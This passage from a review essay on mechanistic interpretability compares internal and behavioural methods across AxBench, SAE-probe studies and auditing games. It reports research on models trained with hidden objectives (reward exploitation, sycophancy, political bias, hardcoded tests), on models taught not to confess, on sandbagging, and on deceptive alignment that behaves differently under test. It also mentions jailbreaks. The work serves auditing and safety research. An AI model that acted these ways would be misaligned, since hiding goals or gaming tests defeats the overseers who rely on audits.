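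Barez and colleagues include tasks of this kind in the evaluation framework they propose for MI. It has five dimensions, four of which concern the model: whether the method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour they account for, whether the results are stable, and whether the components cause the behaviour. The fifth is human interpretability, which asks whether people can understand and use the explanation. The researchers recommend reporting all five and describe four tasks for the last:

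- **Prediction.** Participants see explanations of a model's components or mechanisms and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
- **Identification.** They look at errors the model has made and try to identify the cause, with and without explanations.
- **Intervention.** They propose ways to fix the errors, and the experimenter measures how often the fixes work.
- **Agreement.** Several people interpret the same thing, such as an SAE feature, and the experimenter checks whether their descriptions match each other and those written by a machine.

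For the prediction task, the measure is a difference:

explanation utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

In the last session of Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time and those without explanations 62.9%, which would be a utility of 21.2 percentage points. For agreement, Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

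κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of labels when chance alone would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. A high κ shows that readers interpret an explanation the same way, but they could share a misunderstanding, so agreement can't replace the prediction task.

The protocol contradicts "need not", and it comes from researchers who present their work as MI. It is also more demanding than most of the experiments above, since recognising what a unit responds to would not be enough to pass. Barez and colleagues don't specify whether participants can still see the explanation while they make predictions, and their only baseline gives participants no explanation. Colin and colleagues' experiment shows why an uninformative explanation is also worth including as a baseline, since people might do better simply because a heatmap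 makes them look more carefully.

Barez and colleagues also allow substitutes for human studies, which they acknowledge are slow, expensive and subjective. For SAEs, they recommend checking whether descriptions are consistent across annotators, who may be humans or models. For circuits, they suggest, among other measures, the trade-off between a circuit's sparsity and the variance it explains, which a researcher can calculate without participants. Expertise can also distort the results of human studies, because an explanation that is clear to an MI researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa. An experimenter therefore has to decide who the explanation is for before recruiting participants.

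## Comparisons between methods that open the model and methods that only observe behaviour

If "mechanistic" named a kind of method, one might expect the label to predict what a method can do. Since 2025, researchers have run differently labelled methods on the same tasks, which makes it possible to check this.

Some of these studies compare methods that use a model's internals with methods that use only its inputs and outputs. Others compare newer MI tools, chiefly SAEs, with older tools that also use internals, such as linear probes. When a probe outperforms an SAE, that is not evidence that behavioural methods would have been enough, because both tools use the model's activations.

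### Steering and detecting concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

In the detection task, each method had to distinguish passages that express a concept from passages that don't. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

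score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model write incoherently about bridges.

| Method | What it uses | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Inputs and outputs | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | Training of a few added weights | – | 0.615 |
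| ReFT-r1 | Activations and labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations and labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Activations and labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Activations and examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
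| Word counts | The text of the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and labelled examples | 0.426 | – |

Prompting adds a written instruction to the input and needs no access to the model's internals. For steering, it worked better than every method that changes activations, including ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. For detection, the best methods did read activations, but their lead was small. Asking a separate language model whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and counting the words in the passage scored 0.914.

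Among the methods that use internals, the older ones detected concepts much better than SAEs did. Difference in means, for example, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. But much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the automated descriptions of their features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering did not improve.

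The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but the worst in the table for steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept may therefore be a poor way to control it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled SAE features with their own supervised pipeline, steering with those features came close to the reference score for LoRA. This weakens the case that SAEs are worse than other tools that change a model's internals. It does not overturn the result for prompting, which had beaten LoRA by a wide margin. Supervision also removes the SAEs' advantage of finding concepts that nobody chose in advance.

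### Sparse autoencoders against probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Both methods classify texts from a model's activations, but the SAE method trains its classifier on a small number of SAE features.

Trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score would make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best method for each dataset on validation data, as a practitioner would, and only then measuring it on test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

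The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, such as small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts, for instance in language. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of these. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared each time they found a strong enough baseline.

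Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model, including requests with jailbreaks (additions meant to get round a model's refusals), then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fit it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

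The team had predicted the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than a full probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that it may be one these SAEs failed to learn. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since a probe trained on their reconstructions did worse than one trained on the original activations. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

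The team did have one success with an SAE, which revealed a flaw in their data. A feature that responds to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data before training any of the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They concede that simpler methods might also have found the flaw, as they had for Kantamneni and colleagues in similar cases.

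Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, use such cases to reconcile the positive and negative findings. They argue that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. Wu, Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues all began with a concept that someone had named, so their main tests could not have shown whether SAEs are good at discovering new ones.

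That defence depends on SAEs finding real features, which is in some doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, although the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. If SAEs are not yet good at extracting features, their poor scores are evidence against SAEs rather than against studying model internals in general.

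The criticism of SAEs came from both sides of the MI–NLPI divide. Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who developed interchange interventions, co-wrote *AxBench*. Nanda co-wrote both studies that compared SAEs with probes.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Audits compare the two kinds of method more directly. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Investigators with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals.

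In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams had different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These games suggest that observing behaviour alone may be insufficient. However, the value of any one kind of access is hard to isolate, because teams also differ in skill and luck and can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

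Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also taught the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

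| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and simple black-box sampling tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text that isn't in the usual chat format. "Scaffolded" means a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool.

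No white-box tool matched the scaffolded black-box tools overall, but white-box tools helped on some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them. In one case, SAE features about regulation and criticism of government helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat. With scaffolded prefilling, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

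These results do not cleanly separate the benefit of studying internals from that of studying behaviour. Without scaffolding, an extra model that wrote prompts, the black-box sampling tools were no better than chat, so most of their advantage came from that model. The SAEs, by contrast, analysed activations from 50 generic prompts. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the expected test results, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent, or better scaffolding for the white-box tools, might narrow the gap.

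### Controlling what the model reveals about itself

An agent with a white-box tool may succeed for reasons unrelated to the tool's access to internals. The tool may only have helped the agent notice behaviour that simple prompting would also have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, such as the brand and colour of a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts.

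Some models learned to state the true rule behind their decisions, some learned no explanation, and some learned to state a false rule confidently. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new input *X*, *D* the ten known decisions, *V* the model's stated explanation, and *W* the output of the tool. For the best possible predictor,

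gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the predictor already knows. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit in which the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69), the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. A real agent is not the best possible predictor, so a tool might still help it by pointing out something it had overlooked in the decisions.

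When a model's explanation matched its true rules, asking for it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

This is evidence that a model's internals can help when its own words don't, but anyone choosing methods by the label "mechanistic" would have picked the wrong ones. The successful methods were forms of feature attribution, which Olah coined "mechanistic" to exclude. They used gradients to score each fact in the input by its influence on the decision. The methods that failed are among the best-known MI tools. On *AxBench*, however, integrated gradients, another attribution method, did worse than guessing. The tasks explain these results better than the labels do, because an agent looking for a rule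 needs to know which facts matter, and attribution provides that information.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Models with implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training can leave clear traces in their activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that nobody had implanted. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused it.

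Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. A second agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- an SAE, with written descriptions of its features;
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations;
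- a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose.

None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after Karvonen and colleagues had another AI model spend a night optimising how the agent used each tool. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so the researchers had little reason to want this outcome. The tools changed the agent's predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

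Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because an agent that could intervene on the model might approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their negative result therefore covers only tools that read activations, while the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic" prioritises interventions. The tools' outputs reflected this difference. An NLA's output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

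Success with black-box methods may also depend on how openly a model displays its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a set of models with planted clinical biases. The rate at which a model stated its bias correlated at 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Strong black-box results on models that readily state their biases may therefore not carry over to models that conceal them. The researchers also recommend testing white-box tools together with black-box outputs, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly prompt the model too. On that view, white-box tools should be judged by how much they add to what prompting already reveals.

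### Choosing methods by their results

Google DeepMind's team made such comparisons the basis of its strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda announced in December 2025, describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. Its rule of "method minimalism" is to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought, and to design something more complex only if those fail.

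All six rules for defining "mechanistic" exclude two of those simple methods, prompting and chain-of-thought reading. The team acknowledges that its proposed scope "includes much non-mech interp work" but calls this the natural approach for "mech interp researchers". Here, "mech interp" refers to people with a shared background, whatever methods they use.

Nanda's own expectations had also changed. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of MI that Nanda once had is "probably dead", because Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The day after publishing the new strategy, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he presented the strategy as a way to have an impact on the safety of today's models.

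A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this approach could give researchers the worst of both worlds. The post distinguishes two standards for judging research: whether it has found something true about how a model works, and whether it has improved a chosen measure of safety. Research on internals is slower and more costly than prompting, so if both are judged by the second standard, the projects that survive will be those that beat the baselines, whether or not they produced understanding. The post gives the example of the NLA, whose developers warn that it may describe things that are not present in the activation, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

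A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable benefit may miss the most important breakthroughs. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

The post allows curiosity-driven research but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to validate the findings. This would not satisfy the critics, who doubt that every real discovery can pass such a test on schedule. There is also a good argument for using proxy tasks. As Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a model's true features against which to check an SAE, so a task with a clear score protects researchers from mistaking a plausible story for understanding. The danger is greatest when researchers choose tasks that prompting can easily solve, and smaller when the task requires knowledge of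 the model, as predicting the effect of an edit to a circuit does.

### Whether to look for mechanisms at all

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that reverse engineering is the wrong aim. Neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and scientists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph of explanation. An explanation that short must leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They add that interpretability research has produced years of excitement but almost no lasting results. In one study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers worked for months to identify the components behind one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

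Their argument about complexity seriously challenges anyone who wants a complete account of a large model. It is weaker against more limited aims, since a meteorologist can explain one storm without explaining all weather. Their evidence is also less one-sided than it appears. They list saliency maps among the failures, but MI's founders rejected those too. They also cite the DeepMind result in which SAEs performed worse than "a simple baseline", but that baseline was a linear probe, which also uses the model's internals.

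Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which still looks inside models but studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. *AxBench* tested linear artificial tomography, a method from the paper that introduced representation engineering. It detected concepts about as well as SAEs with automatic descriptions and steered slightly worse. This result covers only one technique, but representation engineering evidently has a mixed record too. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as part of MI, so the dispute is partly about the level at which to study internals and partly about which methods to call MI.

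*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* (2026) goes further and calls the demand for mechanisms a double standard. People trust surgeons and pilots because of how they perform, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and use anaesthetics without a complete account of how these work. The paper proposes a benchmark that would compare how well any method, behavioural or internal, predicts what a model will do under increasingly difficult conditions.

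Linear probes can be excellent or useless, depending on the task. In a pilot study, a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.501 on data unlike its training data, compared with 0.104 for a method based on behavioural features. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect, always answering "50%" gives 0.25, and being completely certain but right only half the time gives 0.5. By contrast, Smith and colleagues' linear probe for detecting harmful requests was almost perfect on new data.

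The comparison with medicine is weak in one respect, because a model might behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, while lithium works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. People can deceive too, but employers have long experience with human motives, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

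Behavioural experiments can answer many questions about a model's reasons, as the renamed parameters showed, but they can't decide between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation researchers can create. Suppose one model always refuses harmful requests, and another refuses them only when it detects a test. If researchers can't imitate real use convincingly, the two models will behave identically in tests, and only their internals could distinguish them. This is a good reason to study internals, but it doesn't show that current tools would find the difference. It also doesn't favour MI in particular, because a simple probe that could detect the model's intention would work as well as a circuit.

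### Comparable methods with different goals

Researchers can compare methods on a shared benchmark, but the methods may have been designed for different purposes. Karvonen and colleagues define an "explanation" as a claim about behaviour that someone can test by changing the prompt, not as an account of the model's internal computation. A researcher could describe a circuit correctly and still fail to predict the effect of a new prompt if that effect depended on other parts of the model.

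A method can also score well without examining the model. On *AxBench*, word counts detected concepts in text almost as well as the best methods that read activations. Word counts depend only on the text, so a high score for detecting concepts can't establish that a method explains how a model represents them.
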